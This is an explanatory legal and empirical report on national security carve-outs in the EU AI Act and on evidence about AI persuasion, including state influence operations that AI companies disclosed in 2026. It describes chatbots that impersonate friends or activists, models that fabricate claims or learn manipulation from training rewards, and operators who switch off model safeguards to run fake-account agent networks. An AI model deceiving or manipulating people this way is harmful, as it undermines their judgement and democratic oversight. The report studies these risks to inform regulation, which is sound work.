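# National security exemptions and state use of manipulative AI

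## What security exemptions are and what counts as manipulative AI

A national security exemption, or carve-out, is a clause that excludes activities done for national security from all or part of a law. Governments have long included such clauses in data protection law and now include them in the first laws on artificial intelligence. Manipulative AI changes people's beliefs or behaviour by deceiving them or impairing their ability to decide for themselves. The exemptions matter here because states are among those with the most reason to use such systems.

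If a company builds a chatbot that calls people in the synthetic voice of an old friend and talks them into emptying their savings, it breaks the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list a chatbot that fakes the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam as an example of deceptive AI. The company could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act does not apply if a member state's intelligence service uses the same chatbot, purely for national security, to scare someone into breaking with their friends. Under the Act's preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU (where member states' ministers adopt EU laws), even a system put on sale for civilian use falls outside the Act when someone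 uses it for national security, whether that user is a public agency or a private contractor.

The service may still be bound by its own country's intelligence law and by human rights treaties. But the drafters of these rules mostly had wiretaps and informers in mind, and it is unclear how well the rules apply to AI systems that persuade people.

### Three ways a law can treat national security

The word "exemption" covers arrangements that work quite differently. One kind leaves national security out of a law's scope altogether, as the AI Act does for systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A regulator can check only whether a system's use really is limited to those purposes. If it is, the Act's ban on manipulation does not apply, however severe the harm.

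Lawmakers can also attach conditions to a national security exemption. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not require states to apply its rules when they are protecting their national security interests, but they must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

Lawmakers can instead keep national security inside the law and let the state argue for limits on people's rights. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, a state may listen to phone calls in the interests of national security if the interference has a basis in law and is proportionate, meaning no greater than its aim justifies. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou finds the AI treaty's exemption hard to justify because the older Convention has always covered national security.

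Security exemptions differ in what a government must justify and to whom. Under the Convention, a government must give a court its reasons for an interference, and the court can reject them. Under a full exclusion, it need only show that its purpose qualifies. A conditional exemption limits a government only as far as its conditions can be enforced, and there is some dispute about whether the AI treaty's conditions have much effect. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the treaty's national security clause a "blanket exemption". A European Commission memorandum of June 2025, published on the EU Monitor site, likewise describes national security activities as simply excluded from the treaty. These descriptions have some merit, since the conditions mostly restate duties that the states already owed under other treaties.

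### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing beliefs or choices through communication, honest or not. For example, a defence ministry might use a chatbot to recruit reservists.

The chatbot might say that it belongs to the ministry, explain the pay, the training weekends and the odds of a posting abroad, and argue that the country is short of people. If a 19-year-old reads this and signs up, the chatbot has used persuasion, which few people would object to.

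The chatbot might instead infer from his messages that he has just lost his job and sleeps badly, write to him at two in the morning, and play on his fear of being useless until signing up feels like the only way out. Even if everything it tells him is true, this is manipulation, because the chatbot gets him to sign up by weakening his ability to decide.

Or it might deceive him by posing as a former classmate who joined last year, or by assuring him that reservists never serve abroad. His reasoning may be sound, but it rests on false information. The two approaches can be combined, as when the fake classmate writes at two in the morning, and the term "manipulative AI" covers both.

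The European Commission uses "persuasion" more narrowly, for influence that is open about itself and leaves people able to weigh the information and choose freely. It describes manipulation as mostly covert and as often playing on psychological weaknesses or cognitive biases. The Commission says people can be manipulated even when they know someone is trying to influence them, because some techniques work on people who are aware of them and still cannot resist. Accurate information does not rule out manipulation either, and the Commission cites an EU consumer law case in which the judges held that correct information can mislead if the presentation distorts the decision. It also says a system can become manipulative without anyone intending it, either by learning from its training data or because manipulating people earned it higher scores in training. A ministry that told its chatbot only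 to raise recruitment could therefore end up with a manipulative one.

Other parts of the Commission's test fit states badly. The Commission suggests that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense, while persuasion benefits both sides. This distinction is useful for judging businesses, but a security service that secretly steers a young man away from a violent group can argue that he benefits most. It may be right, but he still had no say. The Commission also gives weight to consent, which a covert operation cannot request without revealing itself. For state campaigns, it is probably more useful to ask whether the influence is hidden, whether its content is false and whether it impairs the target's judgement.

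### Whom a state tries to influence

An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to change what a chosen audience thinks or does. The law treats these operations very differently depending on the audience.

Deceiving enemy forces is an old and mostly lawful part of war. The Hague Regulations of 1907 allow ruses, and the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists misinformation among the permitted ones. The Protocol forbids perfidy, which includes killing or wounding an enemy after gaining their trust by pretending to surrender or to be a civilian. A cloned voice that orders an enemy unit to retreat would generally count as a ruse. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, list these treaties among the rules that govern military AI where the AI Act does not apply. They have little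 faith in enforcement, which tends to come years later, if at all.

Foreign civilians have the least protection. In wartime, the 1977 Protocol prohibits violence, or threats of it, meant mainly to terrorise them, but it does not ban propaganda. In peacetime, international law forbids states to coerce one another in their internal affairs, but lawyers disagree about when covert persuasion becomes coercion. Civilians cannot vote a foreign government out and would struggle to sue it. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges a state to protect people within its jurisdiction, and it is hard to argue that reading a state's posts from another country brings someone within that state's jurisdiction.

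A state's own residents have the most protection. They have constitutional and human rights against it and can take it to court. Citizens also choose the government, so a government that secretly shapes what they believe interferes with the main check on its power. Partly for that reason, several democracies restrict what their armies and foreign intelligence services may direct at people at home.

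The AI Act's exclusion draws no such lines, because it depends on the purpose of the use. A campaign to demoralise an invading army and a covert campaign among a country's own voters both fall outside the Act if each is solely for national security. The reasons in the preamble fit the first campaign better than the second. For military uses, the Council of the EU text cites public international law as the more appropriate framework, which makes sense for enemy soldiers. For national security, it cites each country's own rules, so residents' protection against covert persuasion depends on those rules and on human rights treaties. Online, a post written for readers abroad will also reach residents who speak the same language.

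### Two European courts

A European who believes that a government has manipulated them might end up before either of two courts, which people often confuse.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, interprets the EU's founding treaties, its Charter of Fundamental Rights and the laws made under them, and has the final say on what the AI Act means. Cases usually reach it when a national judge sends it a question or the European Commission sues a member state. Its interpretations bind the courts and governments of all 27 member states, and national judges must set aside domestic law that conflicts with EU law. Its authority covers only EU law, and the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as "the sole responsibility" of each member state. The Court and the governments have clashed repeatedly over how far that provision removes security measures from EU law.

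The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is part of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and includes Britain, Turkey, Ukraine and every EU member. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 established the court. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), which argues for tighter limits on the AI treaty's exemption, points out that no state can join the Council without ratifying the 1950 convention. Individuals can complain directly to the court once they have tried the courts at home. A judgment binds the state in the case, and other governments have good reason to follow it because they can expect the same result if someone sues them. The court cannot strike down a national law, but it can find a violation and award compensation.

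The EU has not joined the Convention, but rights in its Charter that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope. For someone targeted by the intelligence service's chatbot, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is the more likely route, because the Convention has no general exclusion for national security. The Convention also has no ban on manipulative AI, so the applicant would have to rely on general rights such as privacy and freedom of expression.

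### The case for exemptions and the worry about them

Governments give three main reasons for exempting security work from ordinary law. The first is secrecy. Under the AI Act, anyone affected can complain to a market surveillance authority, and a rule that chatbots must disclose that they are machines would expose an undercover operation that used one. The second is speed, since an agency trying to stop an attack may not have time to collect approvals. The third is national responsibility: voters hold their own government to account for their safety, so their own parliament should make the rules for its security services. Constantino and van der Linden suggest that the Commission also had a tactical motive, which was to avoid member states suing over whether the EU had the power to legislate at all.

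The argument from national responsibility is strongest where the national rules are good. Constantino and van der Linden give the example of the Netherlands, whose 2017 intelligence law already requires the services to ensure that their data is accurate and complete and to use trustworthy models. This arguably matches the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and reliability. If so, further EU rules would add little. They are not persuaded, because the argument does not help people in countries whose services have a worse record. Their comparison also covers only data quality and oversight, and does not show that Dutch law has an equivalent to the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

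These reasons also support measures short of a full exclusion. The need for secrecy supports review behind closed doors by someone with a security clearance. The need for speed supports letting an agency act first and seek approval soon after. The AI Act already allows this for police, who in an emergency may start live facial recognition and request authorisation within 24 hours. National responsibility supports having a national overseer instead of a European one. None of these reasons justifies having no outside check at all without further argument, and defenders of the exemptions would have to say that existing national oversight already provides such a check.

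Critics worry most that the government that wants the exemption also decides, at least at first, what counts as national security. Verfassungsblog notes that the member states share no common definition, and that national security is very hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing and is still covered by the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that governments will get much use out of the exemption, because companies may not find it worthwhile to build separate systems for security clients alone. That may hold for specialised surveillance tools, but it is less reassuring for chatbots, since an agency can often change what a general-purpose model does just by changing its instructions.

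There is some evidence from welfare programmes that governments overuse national security claims. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes BOSCO, software that Spain introduced in 2017 to decide who gets help with electricity bills. When the civil society group Civio asked for the source code in 2018, the government refused, citing national security. Serbia's government gave the same reason when the country's equality commissioner asked to see an algorithm used in social services. Neither case involved persuasion or the AI Act's exemption, but it is hard to see how help with electricity bills affects the survival of the state. Prabu and Wisniak work for an organisation that campaigns against broad exemptions, and some of their other examples are fears about what might happen. Hungary, for instance, has not invoked national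 security for its use of facial recognition against Pride marchers.

Spain's Supreme Court rejected the security claim in 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code, so courts can review such claims. But the case took seven years and depended on Civio knowing that BOSCO existed, whereas the target of a covert chatbot would not know there was anything to ask for.

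## How well AI persuades: experiments and state campaigns caught in 2026

The evidence on how well AI persuades comes mainly from experiments and from AI companies' reports on state-linked campaigns they found in their own customers' accounts. In the experiments, researchers paid people to talk politics with chatbots and measured how far their opinions moved. The effects were large among people who sat through a conversation, but most of the campaigns caught in 2026 reached few real readers.

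### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of the experiments. It ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 76,977 adults in the UK, and used 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

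The chatbots moved people's average rating by 9.4 points, for example from 45 to 54. This does not mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides. People who had disagreed at the start moved further, by 15.2 points on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

On 4 December 2025, the day that paper came out, *Nature* published a companion study by Hause Lin and colleagues on candidates instead of policies. Twelve models argued for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the 2024 American race, the chatbots moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters about 1.5 points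 towards Trump. The shifts in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points, perhaps because Americans had already heard so much about both candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Covert campaigns give no such warning, and it is unclear whether the warning made participants more resistant or more willing to go along.

Lin and colleagues could compare their chatbots with political advertising only by using the results of older experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the two directly, testing seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. In one experiment, participants watched an unrelated video, watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition,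 or discussed the same proposal with a chatbot. The tuition video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20. On the minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points and the advertisement had an effect of 5.9, although a software fault forced the researchers to take the advertisement's figure from an earlier study and adjust it.

These figures count people who ended up in favour, so they can't be compared with Hackenburg's, which are points on a scale. The comparison was also uneven, because the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words across seven exchanges, several times what a person can say in a minute. Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how long either effect lasted. Still, a campaign seems to gain more by getting someone to talk to a chatbot than by showing them an advertisement.

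### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Tailoring, where a system studies a person and picks the argument most likely to work on them, has so far added little to AI's persuasiveness, though much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns it. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's own explanation of their view, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

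Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain in persuasion from letting people reply to the AI, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The second result comes from a much larger sample and is probably the better guide. To tailor the persuasion, both teams used the kind of information that a political party might hold. An intelligence service might have someone's private messages or medical history, and the experiments do not show how persuasive a chatbot could be with that information.

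Added training mattered more than tailoring, at least for weaker models. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download Llama, so a government could do the same without asking an AI company. The method added much less to models already heavily trained by their developers. Larger models were also more persuasive, but the researchers estimated that ten times the computing power would add only 1.6 points.

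The number of checkable facts a chatbot used was the best predictor of how well it persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, and the most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. When Chen and colleagues tried the same instruction, it made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13.

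Claims were less accurate when models made more of them. Fact-checking software rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, but accuracy for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. Persuasion training also lowered accuracy. Telling a model to invent information made it no more convincing, which suggests that falsehood itself was not what persuaded people. David Rand of MIT, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." In the *Nature* study, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims, though all the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

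A state therefore gains little by having a chatbot lie and loses little if the chatbot is careless with facts. Much of what these experiments measured was open argument, which would not count as manipulation. But when a third of a chatbot's factual claims are wrong, as with GPT-4o under that instruction, people are making choices based on false information.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

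In 2026 a team from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI conversations used six models from the same four companies, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. In the first three studies, on ten British policy questions, the average shifts were as follows.

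| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Returning elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The human debaters chose the issues, the researchers paid them for eight hours of preparation, and the best of them won £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

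The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, and how much they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was wrong. The researchers suggest that long, fast messages may leave people less chance to think of objections. If so, even open argument could weaken people's judgement at this volume, though the experiments did not test that directly.

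In a fourth study, the AI was also better at raising money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised funds for the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 people from the first three studies, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. A government that wanted lasting change would probably have to keep talking to people, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The decay would hardly matter for a campaign in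 the last week before an election.

### The campaigns that AI companies disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine influence operations that the company found among users of its Claude models, several with links to governments.

Three Iranian accounts belonged to people working in or for state propaganda institutions, who used Claude largely for planning. The first institution was the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which answers to the culture ministry and has attachés abroad. The second, the Islamic Propaganda Office of the north-eastern province of Khorasan Razavi, ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The third was the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization. Claude drafted doctrine manuals, campaign plans, fictitious personas and lists of targets. For the Islamic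 Culture and Communications Organization, it also produced a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral.

They also used it to write propaganda. The Mashhad group ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists rewrote the security services' public reports to sound as if they came from people with no apparent link to the state. The Bina user drafted messages in the official voice of a spokesperson for the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological military force. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, operators attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND. They wrote in six languages and planned to write in twenty, but the audience that Anthropic could document best was in Iran. Channels sympathetic to the Guards spread the material to Persian speakers on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging platform.

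Four other accounts belonged to people who wrote for Russian state media and used Claude as a sub-editor. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles for Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. The same person spread fabricated claims about Maia Sandu, Moldova's president, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Related outlets repeated the stories, making them seem independently confirmed. A contractor wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service, aimed at Latin America, and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to write on-screen headlines and voiceover scripts, using material from the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service. At least one of those texts went on air. Anthropic could match only some of Claude's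 output to published items, which ranged from broadcast copy to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. A social media team at a private technology company working for provincial governments probably ran the first. Its operators generated comments and cartoons in which supposed ordinary Americans complained that data centres were driving up their electricity bills, and posted them on X alongside genuine news stories. They also targeted overseas Chinese critics of the government, including the dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him.

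OpenAI could not establish which institution was behind the second cluster, though its users wrote in terms typical of China's police system. They produced cartoons and short comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy, with instructions to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. They wrote for readers in the United States, Italy, Japan and Taiwan. A connected group of accounts on X spread false stories that ChatGPT had leaked its users' data. OpenAI had reasons to publicise these two cases, since it was a target and has a commercial interest in data centres, but it reported that neither had gained much of an audience.

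### How the companies rate reach

Both companies rate operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an analyst of influence operations, devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. In Category One, a message stays in one community on one platform. In Category Two, it spreads to several platforms or several communities, and in Category Three, to several of both. Category Four means that mainstream media have carried it, Category Five that celebrities have amplified it, and Category Six that it has prompted a policy response or a call for violence.

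OpenAI placed the Chinese activity in Category One. Anthropic put the Iranian operations in Category Three and gave its highest rating, Category Four, to a Russian operator in the Central African Republic. That operator used Claude to write pro-Russian material for Radio Lengo Songo, which investigators say the Wagner mercenary group set up and paid for. The station already had listeners, as did the Russian television and news services. Most of the other content drew little or no genuine response, and Anthropic found the widest real reach came through state media.

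In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but thinks it remains open whether they change public opinion. The first claim has held up well. As Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* notes, researchers from Georgetown, Stanford and OpenAI predicted in 2023 that language models would draw more actors into influence operations and increase outsourcing. Since then, Anthropic has found one staff member at a Russian outlet doing work that would normally take an editorial team, and OpenAI has found a private contractor serving Chinese provinces. Neither company has shown that these operations changed anyone's mind.

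The Breakout Scale could not show whether a campaign persuaded people, because it measures how far a message travels. A story that a million people see and dismiss scores higher than one that persuades fifty. Persuasion is also not always the aim. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes a study by Clemson University researchers of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories about Ukraine's president. The researchers followed the stories through social media and into Google searches because they think Russia now mostly tries to change what people talk about.

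Chatbots can also spread a campaign's claims, which the scale was not built to measure. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention and may trust the answer more than a stranger's post.

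### Why the experiments and the campaigns differ

Attention probably accounts for most of the gap. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation on policy lasted 14 minutes. People see a fake account's post among everything else on their screens, and most scroll past it. The text could still persuade those who read it, since a single 200-word message in the 2025 experiments moved its readers by about 7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues think that the number of people who see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is, and they doubt that such long conversations would be easy to reproduce outside a paid survey.

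The campaigns also made little use of conversation, where the experiments found the largest effects. Most used AI to write posts, articles and internal plans. Anthropic did find two operations that used AI in conversations. People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. The other served the Chinese government's interests and tried to recruit informants on Uyghur units in the Syrian army. Its operator, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to draft messages in the local dialect, translate the replies and pick out people under financial strain or separated from their families.

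Operations of this sort would score very low on the Breakout Scale, but a security service that wants three informants has succeeded once it gets them. These operations are also closer than any of the fake news sites to the covert chatbot that steers one young man, since they are hidden and play on the target's weaknesses. Low measured reach is a good reason to doubt that AI propaganda is swinging elections, but it is not a good reason to dismiss one-to-one manipulation.

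### What goes unseen

Successful covert operations are the least likely to come to light, and those that companies catch have made some mistake. Even a caught operation may have been more effective than it appears, because Anthropic cannot follow content once it leaves Claude. Anthropic also often closes accounts while a campaign is still being built, which limits the campaign's reach. It chose its cases as the most notable and novel it had found, so they are not a representative sample. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* adds that Iran's internet blackouts have left large gaps in what outsiders know. From what it could see, the security firm judged that AI had improved Iran's tactics without changing its strategy.

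The experiments also have limits. Researchers need consent, so they tested only people who had agreed to take part. People who would refuse such a conversation may react differently. Every participant talked to a stranger. Messages between friends can be unusually effective, and a chatbot posing as a former classmate would gain some of the trust people place in friends, but no experiment described here measured how much. The last conversations took place in May 2026, and more capable models have come out since.

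AI companies also see only what happens on their own systems. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations favours Chinese models that run on local computers. Lawfare, a national security publication, has discussed apparently leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy. They describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that can collect millions of data points a day and build psychological profiles. Such documents show what a company wants to sell and may overstate what its system can do.

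Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had combined downloadable Chinese models with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Hundreds of agents ran networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok with little human involvement. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse. The reporters' sources were security researchers and American officials, some of them anonymous, who called the campaigns crude.

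Democracies are interested too. Biddle (2025) reported in *Pentagon Document* that the United States wanted AI for propaganda campaigns overseas. An AI company can close the account of a customer who breaks its rules, but it cannot cut off a government that runs a downloaded model on its own servers.

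## The EU AI Act: a ban on manipulation that stops at national security

When AI companies cannot stop a government from using manipulative AI, any limit has to come from law. The EU's most direct limit is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has banned harmful manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 2(3) exempts national security uses. Even outside national security, the ban applies only where significant harm is likely, so it can miss political manipulation, which often does a little harm to a great many people.

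### What the ban requires

A practice is illegal under Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets four conditions: someone supplies or uses an AI system, the system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, the techniques distort people's behaviour, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission explains each condition in its 2025 guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

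Suppose a chatbot poses as a supporter of a protest movement. It joins the movement's group chats, messages members privately and falsely tells them that the organisers are stealing donations. A few thousand people who would have gone to the next demonstration stay at home.

Supply or use is easy to show here. The ban covers selling a system, giving it away and using it, and the Commission also applies it to a public authority that builds a system for itself. A ministry that wrote its own chatbot would be both the provider (the supplier) and the deployer (whoever uses the system under their own authority). A deployer who turned a customer service bot into a fake activist would also be responsible, even if the provider's terms forbade it.

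The protest chatbot also clearly meets the condition on techniques. Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash past too fast to notice, work without people's awareness. Manipulative techniques exploit people's weaknesses, and deceptive ones rely on false or misleading information. The chatbot is deceptive because it gives false information about its identity and the organisers, whether or not its operator meant any harm.

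Much political persuasion by AI would not meet this condition. The Commission considers it lawful persuasion when a chatbot admits to being one and argues from accurate facts, and arguing from facts also persuaded people most in the experiments. Chatbots that get facts wrong by accident are harder to classify. The Commission does not usually treat a model's invented facts as deception if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. But this exception does not cover sensitive settings where serious harm is likely, and the Commission lists elections among them. A campaign chatbot that got a third of its claims wrong might therefore count as deceptive.

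The technique must also distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The Commission takes its test from EU consumer law and asks how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. If a system tailors its messages to each person, an authority can look at the effect on a particular individual instead. It has to prove only that the technique was likely to distort behaviour, not that anyone actually decided differently.

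Staying away from a demonstration because of a lie about its organisers would count as a decision, and so would a vote. A change of opinion alone probably would not. The Commission includes opinions and beliefs when it describes how a system can impair someone's choices, but the article requires a decision. A shift in opinion from 45 to 54 on a 100-point scale, like those in the experiments, may never lead to one.

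Significant harm is much harder to show. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. People who skipped a demonstration have not been injured or lost money, and may never find out what happened. The movement has lost several thousand marchers, but the Commission mostly treats wider harm to society as an addition to harm to individuals, and it expects the effects on individuals to be material in every case. It also wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Its political examples tend to involve violence, such as a chatbot that promotes terrorist content or one that exploits migrants' discontent to push them towards violent extremism.

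The ban can arguably be read more widely, because it covers harm to groups as well as to individuals. The Commission's list of factors includes how many people are affected and whether the harm can be undone, and an election is hard to undo. The Commission also asks authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects. An authority could argue that a system that deceives 50,000 voters in a close race harms the whole electorate. No court has tested this argument, and it is hard to reconcile with the instruction to read the ban narrowly. It would be much stronger if the manipulation also led to violence or to serious loss for particular people.

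The operator could also claim that its system benefited people. One of the Commission's examples of a harmless system is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefit to their health outweighs the discomfort. A government that expected a movement to turn violent could make a similar argument for keeping people away from it.

Two other EU rules partly overlap with this ban. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and does not require that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission extends this to temporary difficulties such as unemployment and debt, but not to grievances or loneliness, which anyone can experience, although an operator targeting a protest movement would look for grievances. Article 5(1)(b) also has a condition of significant harm.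 The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising has no such condition. It requires advertisers to label political advertisements and to get explicit consent before using personal data to target people online. Disclosure duties work on campaigns that operate openly, and would probably do little about a fake activist in a group chat.

### What "exclusively" means

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act to the extent that they are sold, supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The current wording appears in a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

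According to *Recital 24* in the AI Act's preamble, "exclusively" applies to a particular sale or use of a system, not to everything the system ever does. A security agency's use of an ordinary commercial chatbot can therefore be exempt even though the Act covers everyone else's use of it. If the agency later uses the chatbot for a purpose the exemption doesn't cover, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use and the agency must make sure the system complies.

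The exemption depends on the purpose, not on who is acting, so a contractor who runs the protest chatbot for an intelligence service is exempt just as the service would be. But an intelligence service that used the chatbot to improve its own reputation before a budget vote would be subject to the Act. The Commission notes that Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, are also subject to it.

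The line between national security and policing is the hardest to draw. The Commission uses the Court of Justice's definition of national security, which covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The Act still applies to police work, including preventing threats to public security. But the Act also treats terrorism as a police matter. Its rules on live facial recognition, which apply only to law enforcement, allow police to use it to prevent a terrorist attack. The same operation could therefore fall inside or outside the Act, depending on how the agency describes its purpose.

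### One chatbot, four users

Suppose first that a domestic intelligence service runs the protest chatbot because it believes the movement is planning to sabotage power stations. If the chatbot has no other purpose, neither the ban nor the rest of the Act applies. Even if the chatbot's lies drove a member to suicide, any remedy would have to come from national law or human rights law. The Act would also not apply to a company that built the chatbot solely for the service.

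If the police run the same chatbot to prevent disorder at demonstrations, the Act applies in full. They would probably still not break the ban, since the people who stayed at home suffered no significant harm. Their case would be much weaker if the chatbot encouraged members to smash windows so that officers could arrest them, because the Commission considers that systems that push people into crime cause significant harm. The police could also argue that their purpose was national security, since police forces as well as intelligence services can have that purpose. That argument would be hard to sustain if they used what the chatbot learned to prosecute someone for vandalism.

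A supplier that sells the chatbot to both the police and the intelligence service has to comply with the Act. Recital 24 requires this when a system has both excluded and non-excluded purposes, which the Commission calls "dual use". The ban covers supply as well as use, so if the chatbot was likely to cause significant harm, the company would break the law by selling it to the police, though it could lawfully sell it to the intelligence service alone. The company might give up the police contract or build a less manipulative version for the police.

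Under Recital 24, security agencies may go on using a dual-use system for national security regardless of the supplier's duties. This matters most for general-purpose chatbots. The Commission expects their providers to build in safeguards against manipulation and to forbid it in their terms of use, and expects deployers not to bypass the safeguards. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine, but an intelligence service that bypasses the safeguards for national security does not breach the Act, though it may breach its contract.

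A foreign government might use the chatbot to keep its emigrants in the EU away from a protest outside its embassy. The Act covers providers and deployers in other countries if the output of their system "is used in the Union". It is unclear whether emigrants who read a message are using the output, but if they are not, the ban can do very little about manipulation from abroad.

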